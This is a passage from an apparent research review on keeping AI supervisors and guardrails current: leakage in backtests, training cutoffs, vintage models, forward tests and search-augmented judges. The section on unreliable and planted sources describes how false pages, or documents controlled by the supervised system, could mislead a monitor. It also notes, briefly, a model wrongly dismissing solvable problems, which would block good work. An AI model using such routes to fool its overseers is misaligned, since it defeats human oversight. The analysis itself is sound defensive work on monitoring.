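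Fine-tuning can also add later knowledge, for instance when a newer model writes the sample verdicts. It can also reveal a leak from an earlier stage of training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), small models were trained on test questions early in a training run. On school mathematics, the contaminated model's score rose, then fell back to the level of an uncontaminated model. After fine-tuning, the contaminated models again led by more than 2 points in nearly every comparison. A tester who checked only before fine-tuning could have missed the leak.

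Search is probably the worst source of leaks. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for each of 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. A language model then checked about 100 pages per question and found later information in a third of them. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave a strong hint, and for 41% at least one gave away the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

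The filter lets later information through in several ways. One page about missile launches dated from 2017, but its owners kept updating it through 2023. A 2016 article was itself harmless, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page described Finland joining NATO in 2023, even though it gave 2020 as its last update. A page can also reveal an outcome by what it omits, as when a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran runs to 2025 and lists no war, which shows that there was none by 2024.

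El Lahib and colleagues had a model forecast 93 questions for which some page gave away the answer. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with pages that didn't give away the answer, no better than with no pages at all, and 0.108 with pages that did.

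They recommend searching a frozen, dated copy of the web instead. This removes the edits and sidebars, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a search engine's ranking may still reflect later knowledge, because pages that turned out to matter rise to the top.

Corrected numbers also leak later information into a backtest. A system built with Google's AI seemed to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions 11% better than the standard combined forecast used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) showed that the Google system had used the final figures, while the official forecasters had only the first reports. The Google system was 31% better when the latest figure available at the time was later revised by a quarter or more, but the two performed equally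 well when that figure hardly changed. An AI judge would get the same unfair help from a database of security flaws whose entries were corrected after the split date.

### Why a drop after the cutoff does not prove leakage

The usual check compares a model's scores on cases from before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier cases, testers suspect that it remembers them. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, made a similar comparison for five leading models, but used only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions, by up to 0.061 on a Brier scale.

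This happens because a model has read a lot about the months just before its cutoff, which gives it a better basis for judging what happens soon afterwards. This is legitimate knowledge, and its gradual loss is the ageing that a backtest of a supervisor is meant to measure.

Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone can't separate forecasting skill from leakage. Suppose a model's average squared error on questions from before its cutoff is 0.15. There may be no leakage, or leakage may have lowered the error from 0.25. The forecasts are identical in both cases, and adding questions only makes the 0.15 estimate more precise. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a backtest is free of leakage.

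This makes results such as those of *LiveMedBench* (2026) hard to interpret. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on medical cases from after their cutoffs than on the whole test. The paper plausibly attributes the drop to both leakage and outdated knowledge, but its scores can't show how much is due to each.

Zhang and Stadie offer two ways out, both of which need information from outside the backtest:

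- **A known cutoff.** Honest knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. A sudden jump in error at that date therefore indicates leakage.
- **A clean comparison model.** If a second model can't have seen any of the outcomes, its decline across the same dates measures recency alone. If the first model declines by 0.05 and the second by 0.04, leakage accounts for 0.01.

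The second model has to be about as sensitive to recency as the first. When Zhang and Stadie used the old and much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the second model, they found an apparent leak of 0.055 in a Qwen model. With GPT-5, which they chose as a better match, the estimate was not significantly above zero.

### Planted leaks and frontier models

To test these methods, Zhang and Stadie made two copies of one model and trained both on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words). They mixed invented news stories about 988 forecasting questions into this text. One copy's stories gave the outcomes, and the other's left them out. One story per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063. The methods found a jump at the right date in the first copy and no significant jump in the second.

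However, the jump was 0.052, about twice the true average leakage of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the first copy had learned to lean towards "no". This made it do worse on later questions and inflated the jump. A jump is good evidence of leakage, but only a rough measure of how much there was.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a backtest substantially. Suppose a model would forecast 40% without any memory of the event, and the event happens, for a squared error of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the reduction perfect memory would give. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a fraction w(2 − w) of its squared error. The reduction is largest where the forecast without memory was badly wrong. In the planted test, 64 stories improved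 the score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. Leakage therefore inflates a supervisor's score most on surprises like HAWK, which are the cases an operator most wants to learn about.

The results for real frontier models were mostly reassuring. None of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed a significant jump at its own cutoff when compared with two models that had later cutoffs. But the smallest jump these tests could reliably detect ranged from 0.05 to 0.11, so most of them might have missed a leak as large as the planted one.

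The exception came from a second test of GPT-5.5, which compared it with forecasts that other GPT-5 models had made before the events. Its advantage over those forecasts fell by 0.078 at its stated cutoff of December 2025, which Zhang and Stadie treat as a detection of leakage. A leak seems likely, but its size is uncertain because the result rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and the drop was 0.034 in the first test.

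### Checking the reasons claim by claim

When a supervisor explains its verdicts, testers can check the explanations for leaks. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split each explanation into single claims and find the earliest date anyone could have known each one. They then weight each claim by its Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction when that claim is added to various combinations of the others. The leaked share is the fraction of the total weight on claims that no one could have known until after the split date. If three claims have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the second leaked, the leaked share is 30%.

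They applied this to 2,769 forecasting questions. The first three rows below cover questions settled before the models' cutoffs, and the last row covers questions settled after.

| Leaked share of the reasoning | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to use only earlier information | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| With date-filtered search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| With search, and leaked claims removed | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
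| With date-filtered search, later questions | 16.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |

The models can't have remembered the outcomes in the last row, so nearly all of the leakage there must have come from search. Without search, the share on these questions was at most 0.6%.

Removing the leaked claims looks very effective, but the filter and the measurement find leaks in much the same way, so both would miss many of the same leaks. The method also can detect only leaks that a model writes down. The leak is plain if a backtested judge rejects HAWK "because its designers withdrew it". But if the judge rejects HAWK because the scheme's security assumptions are too new, that concern was already public in May, and nobody can tell whether the judge would have given it such weight without knowing what happened in July.

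### Stated cutoffs

All of these methods depend on knowing when a model's training data ends. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and used a statistical method to find the dates when the models' answers suddenly got worse.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
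| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

One reason for the early drops is that a recent copy of the web is full of old pages. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes a study by Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and colleagues, who showed models successive versions of the same documents and measured how well they predicted each one. In many cases, the models' knowledge of a subject stopped well before the stated cutoff. Ai2 publishes the training data of its Olmo model, so the researchers could trace this to old pages and to the removal of near-duplicates, which can leave only an outdated version.

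Measured cutoff dates are not exact either. For Llama-3.3-70B, Pęzik and colleagues found drops ten and three months before the stated cutoff, while *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* reported ten quarters. Some models also refuse to discuss recent events they have read about, which looks the same as ignorance in this kind of test.

An operator therefore needs two dates. The earliest measured drop is the safe choice for deciding how far to trust a supervisor's stored knowledge. A backtest can more safely avoid leakage by starting after the latest date on which anything could have entered the training data, plus a margin. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, had a fair amount of information about the seven months after its stated cutoff. A backtest of GPT-OSS-120B that started at the measured drop in September 2023 would include ten months that OpenAI says the training data covers.

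### Models trained only on older text

A more thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before the split date. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, calls these vintage models. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, he imagines one whose training data stops in 2019 and which has to forecast the pandemic month by month as the evidence comes in. He estimates that a state-of-the-art model might cost more than $200 million to train. To save money, developers could train on text in date order, save a copy of the model when it reaches 2021, and continue training the original. He doesn't expect vintage models to be completely free of leakage, because which old texts survive depends on what later generations cared about.

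Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024), in *Time Machine GPT*, released a series of such models, each trained on text up to a different date. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, built ChronoGPT, which has 1.5 billion parameters and a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. They used it to predict the next day's share prices from news headlines. It did about as well as a much larger Llama model trained on text from the whole period, so leakage probably gave Llama little help. He, Lv and colleagues stress that this result depends on the model and the task. Leakage matters more in a case like HAWK, where remembering the failure settles the verdict, than in predicting daily share prices, where remembering that a company went bankrupt in 2009 is little help in guessing how its shares moved on a particular day in 2008.

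The best-known vintage model is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) measured the model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, in bits per byte of text. Surprise is higher when the model assigns the wording a lower probability. It rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The rise is consistent with a model going out of date, but the measure doesn't separate unexpected events from unfamiliar wording. Surprise at a moon landing may be high because the model gave the event a low probability, or because the description uses words that were rare in the training text. The levelling off may mean only that the text was already about as unfamiliar to the model as it could be.

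The vintage model talkie is contaminated with later facts, although Levine and colleagues call vintage models free of contamination by construction. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the current one contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training data through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Modern software for transcribing scanned pages also tends to insert them. Fine-tuning is another source of modern influence, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's answers at that stage. The smaller version wrote in lists afterwards, like a modern website. Levine and colleagues hope to use vintage models as the judges in future.

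It's doubtful how much of this applies to a modern supervisor, because a model's decline at a job is only meaningful if the model could do the job in the first place. When Levine and colleagues showed talkie examples of Python code, it managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples, so it could not have reviewed the HAWK change in any year. Talkie would also be a poor comparison model for a frontier system, for the same reason GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

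Small vintage models would be more useful on easier work. Researchers could have each year's version of ChronoGPT sort the German newspaper's reader comments, or an English equivalent, and measure how much accuracy drops with each year of age. Repeating this with larger models would show whether the drop shrinks with size. Levine and colleagues plan a similar study of forecasting, to learn how accuracy improves with model size and declines for more distant events.

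### Tests whose answers do not exist yet

A forward test asks about things that haven't happened, so no model can have read the answers. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) regularly runs such tests as contests between AI systems and people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. An operator who chose a bot without knowing its record should therefore expect worse results than those of the top-ten team.

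Other forward tests support this. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the summer's Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result against people with outstanding forecasting records.

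A system may be good even when its backtest was too leaky to show how good it was. After the dispute over hospital admissions, Google's researchers entered a substantially revised version of their system in the next season's real-time contest, and Bracher and Funk note that it came first for all three diseases.

The company could run a forward test of its judge quite cheaply. It would store every verdict with its date and reasons, then have engineers judge a sample again in August, using what they know by then. The drawback is that the company would have to wait for the result, which would then describe a judge that is six months old. Developers of forecasting bots get around this by using both backtests and forward tests. According to Hindustan Times, they rerun a bot on snapshots of past data to see which changes help, then use contests to check whether the improvement was real.

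Unpublished problems are a quicker substitute. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 research calculations in theoretical physics whose answers had never appeared in public. A typical one would take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web search and 46 without. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leakage, but it is unlikely to explain a score this high.

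### From forecasting and solving to judging

The forecasting results show that AI systems can reason well about events after their training, which is encouraging for supervisors. But the forecasting bots can take their time and read the latest news before they answer, whereas the HAWK judge had no news. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that AI's judgment is generally worse than people's and that it makes up for this with research that would take a person a week. A supervisor that has to rule on thousands of actions an hour can't do that much research on each one. Guardrails also face attackers who try to trick them, while nobody writes Metaculus questions to trick the bots.

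Skill at solving problems is closer to skill at judging answers, because a supervisor that can work out the answer itself can compare a response with it. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong. When they asked the experts to recheck, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right each time. An AI judge that trusted the original answer key would have rejected these correct answers, but one as good at physics as Astra could have flagged the disagreement.

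But Astra was not asked to review the experts' solutions, and the experts decided who was right. Working without the web, it also wrongly dismissed two problems as impossible, and a supervisor that did the same would block good work. Zhou and colleagues found that skill at solving problems helped judges less when the answers came from strong models. The experts' mistakes would make a good direct test, which would involve giving a model the original solutions mixed with correct ones and counting how many of the errors it finds.

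## Do search and other tools keep a supervisor current?

With a search tool, the HAWK judge could have found the notice of withdrawal in September and rejected the change. Five things would have to go right:

1. The judge notices that it needs to look something up.
2. It finds a page with the current answer.
3. It opens the page instead of relying on the preview in the search results.
4. It believes the page over its stored knowledge.
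5. It applies what it has read to the verdict.

If each of the five steps works 95% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole process works 77% of the time. If the judge notices only 70% of the cases that need a lookup, the figure falls to 57%, and a better search engine can't help with the cases it misses.

### Noticing that a lookup is needed

Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, tested AI agents with web search on people who had died or left office after the agents' training. They asked some questions directly, such as whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare was alive, and others indirectly, such as which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword to a new book. At high reasoning effort, nearly all the agents answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. On the indirect ones, accuracy was lower by a median of 27.5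 percentage points, because the agents kept recommending dead people. The gap was 15 points for people who had left office, perhaps because models predict that officeholders will change.

Most agents that missed a person's death had never checked for it. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search on 23% of the requests involving someone who had died, even at high effort. GPT-5.4 searched on 97.5% of them and did best, so the problem looks fixable. The gap is wider than it would be in ordinary use, because Phukan and colleagues kept only requests for which the agent named the dead person every time when it couldn't search. But an outdated supervisor makes this same kind of confident mistake.

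Most of a supervisor's cases are indirect questions. For example, a code change that uses HAWK doesn't prompt the supervisor to check whether HAWK is still a candidate. The company's rule makes the question direct by requiring that check. Operators can write similar checks into a judge's instructions, but only for changes they foresee.

Whether a model with search notices outdated information also depends on what it is asked to do. *Retrieved but Not Read* describes a test in which models with search received short fact sheets, each with one outdated line. GPT-OSS-120B missed the outdated line 17% of the time when asked whether the sheet was accurate, but 66% of the time when asked only to add sources. Six of the seven model configurations did worse when they only had to add sources. An AI judge asked to check an answer's citations may therefore miss that the answer is out of date.

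Even an explicit cue doesn't always trigger a search. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2026) asked four models 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, such as who currently runs a company. In tests from August 2026, the models searched for 87.5–93.9% of them and got all the others wrong.

### Finding the right page

The four models answered only 61–71% of Kale's questions correctly, although the answers were widely reported. Each model could search at most twice per question.

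| Model | Right after one search | Right after two searches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% of 178 questions | 69% of 87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 84% of 154 | 68% of 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% of 214 | 27% of 56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% of 254 | 1 of 8 |

Models mostly search again when the first attempt has failed, so the right-hand column contains the harder questions, and these figures don't show that the second search did any harm. They do suggest that a second search seldom succeeds after the first has failed, especially for the Claude models.

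In an experiment in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a single search missed some of the evidence for 19 claims about Wikipedia content, even though the document store contained all of it. Follow-up searches completed the evidence for at most three claims in any dataset. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) notes that models tend to reject a claim when a shallow search finds no support for it, but that searching further can bring in noise and contradictions. A supervisor checking something that happened yesterday will find few pages about it, so it could easily reject a true claim.

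Accuracy on Kale's questions rose to 85–91% with a much simpler setup. A program ran a Google search for every question, had the model summarise the titles and previews of the top two results, and gave it the summary. The setup changed both the search engine and who decided when to search, so it is unclear which mattered more. An operator who knows that every case needs a lookup can have a program search every time instead of letting the model decide.

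Kale also reports that search makes models overconfident, but that finding is based on a separate set of older questions, and the published tables for those questions conflict. In one table, GPT-5 answers 75.5% of them correctly without search, while the figures in another imply that it answered at most 47% correctly.

### Opening the page and believing it

The main experiment in *Retrieved but Not Read* tests models on 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest stated training cutoff among the models. The facts include drug labels, company revenues and athletes' clubs. For nearly every fact, all seven configurations received the same ten search results, which always included a page with the current answer, so the models did not have to find it themselves. They could open pages or answer from the previews. One configuration used GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6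 models, and the other six used open models.

In some of the tasks, the model had to decide whether a claim was accurate, which is close to a supervisor's job. The configurations scored 46–58% on these claims without search and 77–94% with it, and each gained between 27 and 42 points. Search is therefore well worth having, though many errors remain.

| What the model did with the results | Stale answers | Answers whose cited page contradicts them |
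|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Cited a page it had opened | 1.3% | 2.3% |

In one case Luna, using OpenAI's own search, wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, five months after he had been replaced. It searched once, opened no pages, and cited an old article on PayPal's website.

The gap between 6.4% and 1.3% probably overstates the benefit of opening pages, because the figures pool strong and weak models. Qwen3-8B, the weakest, opened no page in 76% of its searches, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B almost always opened one. Luna judged 97.5% of claims correctly with OpenAI's own search and 89.6% with the fixed results, even though it answered from previews more than half the time with OpenAI's search and only 10% of the time with the fixed results. OpenAI's search returned about 23 results at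 a time instead of ten, so the extra previews may have made up for opening fewer pages.

Search previews are more useful for some subjects than others. They showed the new club for 72% of the athletes, but also the old club for 70%. For drug labels, they contained the current wording only 8% of the time. Checking rules or technical documents is usually more like checking drug labels, so a supervisor will have to open the page.

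Another test used 50 claims that an athlete still played for his former club. The table shows how often three models endorsed the outdated claim. Totals are below 50 where a model gave empty replies.

| Model | No documents | Search results to choose from | Right page already in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
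| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma opened no page in any of its 14 failures, and it got all 14 cases right when the page was in the prompt. This is better evidence than the pooled rates that reading pages helps, because it compares each model with itself. But Qwen did much worse with search than with no documents. This is probably because old pages led Qwen to endorse claims that it would otherwise have said it could not verify, which was an answer the models were allowed to give.

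Qwen failed eight times even when it was given the right page. To investigate why an old answer wins, the researchers estimated how strongly the same three models favoured each club at each layer. One prompt stated the old club as fact, and another did the same but added the player's current page. The page raised the new club's score whether or not the model updated correctly, but it lowered the old club's score sharply in the successes and far less in the failures. In Qwen's failures, the new club led for several of the upper layers before the old one overtook it near the end.

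The prompt presented the athlete's old club as the current one, so both the text and the model's memory supported the old answer. The experiment is therefore a poor test of stored knowledge alone, but it resembles supervision fairly well, because a supervisor always sees the claim it is judging. The analysis covers only athletes' transfers and doesn't prove what causes the failures.

Repeating the question after each opened page is a cheap partial remedy. It corrected 41 of 157 failed fact-sheet checks.

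### Why two studies blame different steps

In Kale, two annotators read a sample of failures and assigned each one a single cause. On the post-cutoff questions, they attributed most failures to poor search queries or poor sources, and at most 16% to a failure to use good evidence.

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that models made more mistakes in using evidence than in finding it. They used 144 harder questions about fast-changing facts, many of which other researchers had refined until leading models failed them. After each failure, they checked whether the model had found the evidence, then ran it again with only the right documents. If it now succeeded, they restored the other documents to see whether those had misled it. For GPT-5.4, 89% of the failures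 involved a mistake in using the evidence and 28% a mistake in finding it, with some involving both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23%. The percentages and significance tests imply that these results come from only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, but the difference between the two kinds of mistake is too large to put down to chance.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If a model finds both an old page and a new one and relies on the old one, that can count as a poor source under Kale's scheme, while Hu and colleagues count it as distraction. The questions also differ. One good page is enough to find out who runs a company, but Hu and colleagues' questions often require combining several. Poor queries are therefore probably the bigger concern when a supervisor checks simple facts, and poor reasoning when it has to reconcile long documents.

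Search can lower a model's overall accuracy. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of Hu and colleagues' questions correctly without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool, but only 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo, both outside tools. Qwen3.8-27B improved with every tool, but it answered only 16.7% correctly without search. Bad search results can do more harm to a model that would often be right without them.

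### Judges that use tools

Most of these experiments tested models that answer questions. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers judges that base their verdicts on explicit checks, such as searching, running code or querying a database.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built such a judge in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* It first selects tools that suit the two responses it is comparing. It can split a response into single facts and search for each one, run code, or check arithmetic. If no tool seems useful, it leaves the verdict to an ordinary judge. Random guessing would be right half the time in each row below.

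| Task and judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

On factual answers, a more detailed prompt produced most of the improvement that the tools did. It told GPT-4o to write its own answer before comparing the two. With an older judge, that method would work only for facts that haven't changed since its training, so the tools may help more on new cases than the two-point gain suggests.

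The gain on programming is more impressive, but it started from a score worse than guessing. The wrong programs came from GPT-4, and judges without tools tended to choose them over the correct ones, possibly because models rate text like their own more highly. Running the programs overcame that bias. It should also help with new software, because a program that calls a function removed last month will fail even if the judge's training data predates the removal.

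Tools didn't help on every task. On hard school mathematics, the detailed prompt without tools beat every version with them. On simple programming tasks, where judges were already over 97% accurate, tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points. Findeis and colleagues also reviewed 30 mistakes on tasks the tools weren't designed for. In nine, the judge picked the wrong tool, such as checking facts when it should have preferred a refusal on safety grounds. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

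A small judge may need training before it can use a tool well. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) let Qwen3-8B run code while comparing pairs of responses, mostly on reasoning tasks. Its accuracy barely changed, from 65.5% to 65.7%. When it scored responses one at a time, running code lowered its accuracy from 61.1% to 56.7%. After training in tool use, it reached 75.7% on pairs and 70.3% on single responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained three to five points from the same kind of tool without this training, so stronger models may not need it.

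Xu and colleagues also trained a version on the same data without code, and it did slightly better than the tool-using version on chat and safety questions, which code can rarely settle. An operator therefore has little reason to give a guardrail a code interpreter just because one helps a model judge mathematics.

Reward models can also use search. *OpenReward* (2025) argues that without it, a reward model judging a long factual report falls back on surface features such as fluency and length. Developers can use fewer resources by searching only when they prepare the training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a reward model whose preference labels came partly from models with web search. Such labels are current when they are made, but the reward model still goes out of date afterward, like any other.

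These judge studies show that tools can improve verdicts, but none of them selected cases newer than the judges' training. The claim checks in *Retrieved but Not Read* are still the closest test of whether tools keep a supervisor current.

### What a search can and cannot supply

A search can supply facts, current rules and documentation, which judges badly need. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes experiments in which a system repeatedly revised its work using a judge's reports. When the judge could not see the material that the system had to respect, the revised work was worse than the original on two of three sets of tasks. A more capable judge didn't make up the difference.

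Documents can't make up for missing skill either. In June, a search for attacks on HAWK would have turned up Nelson and colleagues' conjecture, which was wrong. Rejecting it took a cryptographer who could build the algorithm and test it. A judge without that ability could only have waited for someone else to do so. Waiting was reasonable for a trial release but would be a poor policy during an attack. Hu and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4-mini answered only 70.8% of their questions correctly when given the right documents and nothing else. Some of the remaining answers were marked wrong because the answer key was out of date in a few places, but many questions were hard to work out from the evidence.

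Search also can't find a standard that nobody has written. Suppose a company's purchasing agents start bargaining with other companies' agents, and one of them bluffs about a rival offer. The company has no policy on bluffing by software. A judge that searches will find essays on negotiation and perhaps another firm's code of conduct, and it may treat one of them as the rule. Findeis and colleagues mainly tested their judge where experts agree, and they warn that the goal of judging is less clearly defined elsewhere. In such a case, the judge should refer the question to the company's managers.

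### Unreliable and planted sources

A supervisor that reads the web can be misled by errors there. Hu and colleagues measured this by adding misleading pages alongside the correct documents. Some of these pages were out of date, and others answered a slightly different question. They also made deceptive pages by putting a new date on old news or changing a name or other detail in a copy of a correct page.

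| Documents given to GPT-5.4-mini | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the right ones | 70.8% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% |
| With outdated pages and ones that answer a different question | 55.6% |
| With deceptive pages too, web addresses shown | 43.1% |
| The same, web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages, which most earlier tests used, did the least damage. The number of misleading pages was similar throughout, so their type mattered more than their quantity.

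The deceptive pages had obviously suspicious web addresses, and a real attacker would choose better ones. The last row may therefore be closer to a deliberate attack. When Hu and colleagues swapped the addresses of good and deceptive pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 23.6 points, because the model was judging pages largely by their apparent source. Judging by source is reasonable unless someone copies a trusted site or gets a false statement onto a real one.

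People trying to get past a supervisor have a reason to plant misleading information where it will search. A developer who wants HAWK approved could publish a false report that the July attack had failed. If the supervisor relies on search previews, two misleading lines might be enough to fool it. The supervised system may also control some of what the supervisor reads, such as the documentation in the system's project folder.

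Asking models to assess each document before answering raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% on deceptive pages with visible addresses, and Qwen3.8-27B improved by a similar amount. On the milder sets, it lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by two or three points.

Operators can also limit the judge to official sources, but those have gaps, as NIST's list did on the day of the withdrawal. Shah and colleagues gave their judges a way to report conflicts between the official record and the documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 standards that the record wrongly listed as in force, and the other three judges rarely or never used it. Hints can also sway a judge that uses tools. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a biasing cue turned some correct verdicts into wrong ones, even when judges could run code and inspect files and were told to investigate first.

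### Is it still the supervisor that was tested?

An operator who adds live search to a validated judge has a new judge, because its verdicts now also depend on a search engine's index and ranking and on what strangers publish. On the same questions, GPT-5.4's accuracy ranged from 36% to 70% depending on the search tool. A search provider could cause that kind of change overnight without touching the model.

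The engineers also can no longer repeat a test exactly because, as Kale points out, nobody can rerun a live web search under the same conditions. A partial solution is to save every page the judge reads along with the judge's verdict. If a verdict later looks wrong, the engineers can give the judge the same pages again and find out whether the fault lay in the pages or in the judge's reasoning. They can also validate the judge on a fixed set of search results, as *Retrieved but Not Read* did, and test the live search separately on a few facts that changed last week.

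Live search can lower a judge's score on old validation cases by making the judge more accurate. Suppose that in September the engineers repeat their test of 500 past changes with live search switched on. A judge that works properly will disagree with the answer key from February on any change that used HAWK, so its score will fall unless the engineers update the key or tell the judge to rule as of February.

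## Can a supervisor tell when a case lies beyond its competence?

A supervisor that makes many mistakes on new cases can still be safe to use if it flags those cases for a person to review. Suppose two AI judges each get 40 of 100 new cases wrong. One flags 50 cases, including 35 of its mistakes, so five mistakes get through. The other flags nothing, so all 40 get through. A test that counts only correct verdicts would rate the two judges equally.

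Even without information about the July attack, the HAWK judge could have avoided its mistake in September by replying that a candidate scheme's status may have changed since January and that someone should check.

### Confidence, disagreement and distance

The simplest warning signal is the judge's own confidence. An operator can ask for it as a number, or read the probability that the model gave to the word "approve". Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a test of 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. The chat models' probabilities did not match how often they were right, but their more confident answers were more often correct, especially in the more capable models. An operator can still catch mistakes with poorly calibrated confidence. For example, if a judge is always 90% sure when it is right and 80% sure when it is wrong, flagging anything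 below 85% catches every mistake.

Another signal is disagreement among supervisors, or among answers from the same supervisor. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a method based on agreement had a calibration error of 0.08 when the language of the questions changed, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. Disagreement is much more informative if the supervisors have different training cutoffs.

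A third signal is how far a case is from the training or validation data. AdaptiveGuard uses this distance to spot unusual prompts. Distance would miss cases like HAWK, where only the right verdict has changed.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared signals for detecting likely mistakes in two small Qwen models, which chose among fixed options in nine settings unlike their training. It measured how often a signal rated a random mistake as riskier than a random correct answer, where guessing gives 50%. Signals based on confidence scored 75–81%. A case's distance from familiar examples, used alone, scored 54% for one model and 50% for the other. Some distant cases were easy, and some that looked familiar were hard.

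Plaut's group found something similar in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ran past it to the end wall. They then let the agent ask for help. Asking when several models disagreed, or when the situation was far from the training data, worked no better than asking at random. Asking when confidence was low worked better, and so did a crude rule that made the agent more likely to ask the longer it had been playing.

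### A second model that predicts mistakes

An operator can also train a second model to predict when the supervisor is wrong. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) did this for three guardrails, using 13 public datasets of jailbreaks, hidden instructions, harmful requests and ordinary prompts. The second model received the text and the guardrail's verdict. The researchers held out each dataset in turn, trained the second model on the other twelve, and tested it on the held-out one.

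| Guardrail | Guardrail's own accuracy | GPT-5.4's accuracy at spotting right and wrong verdicts | The same for a fine-tuned Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 73% |
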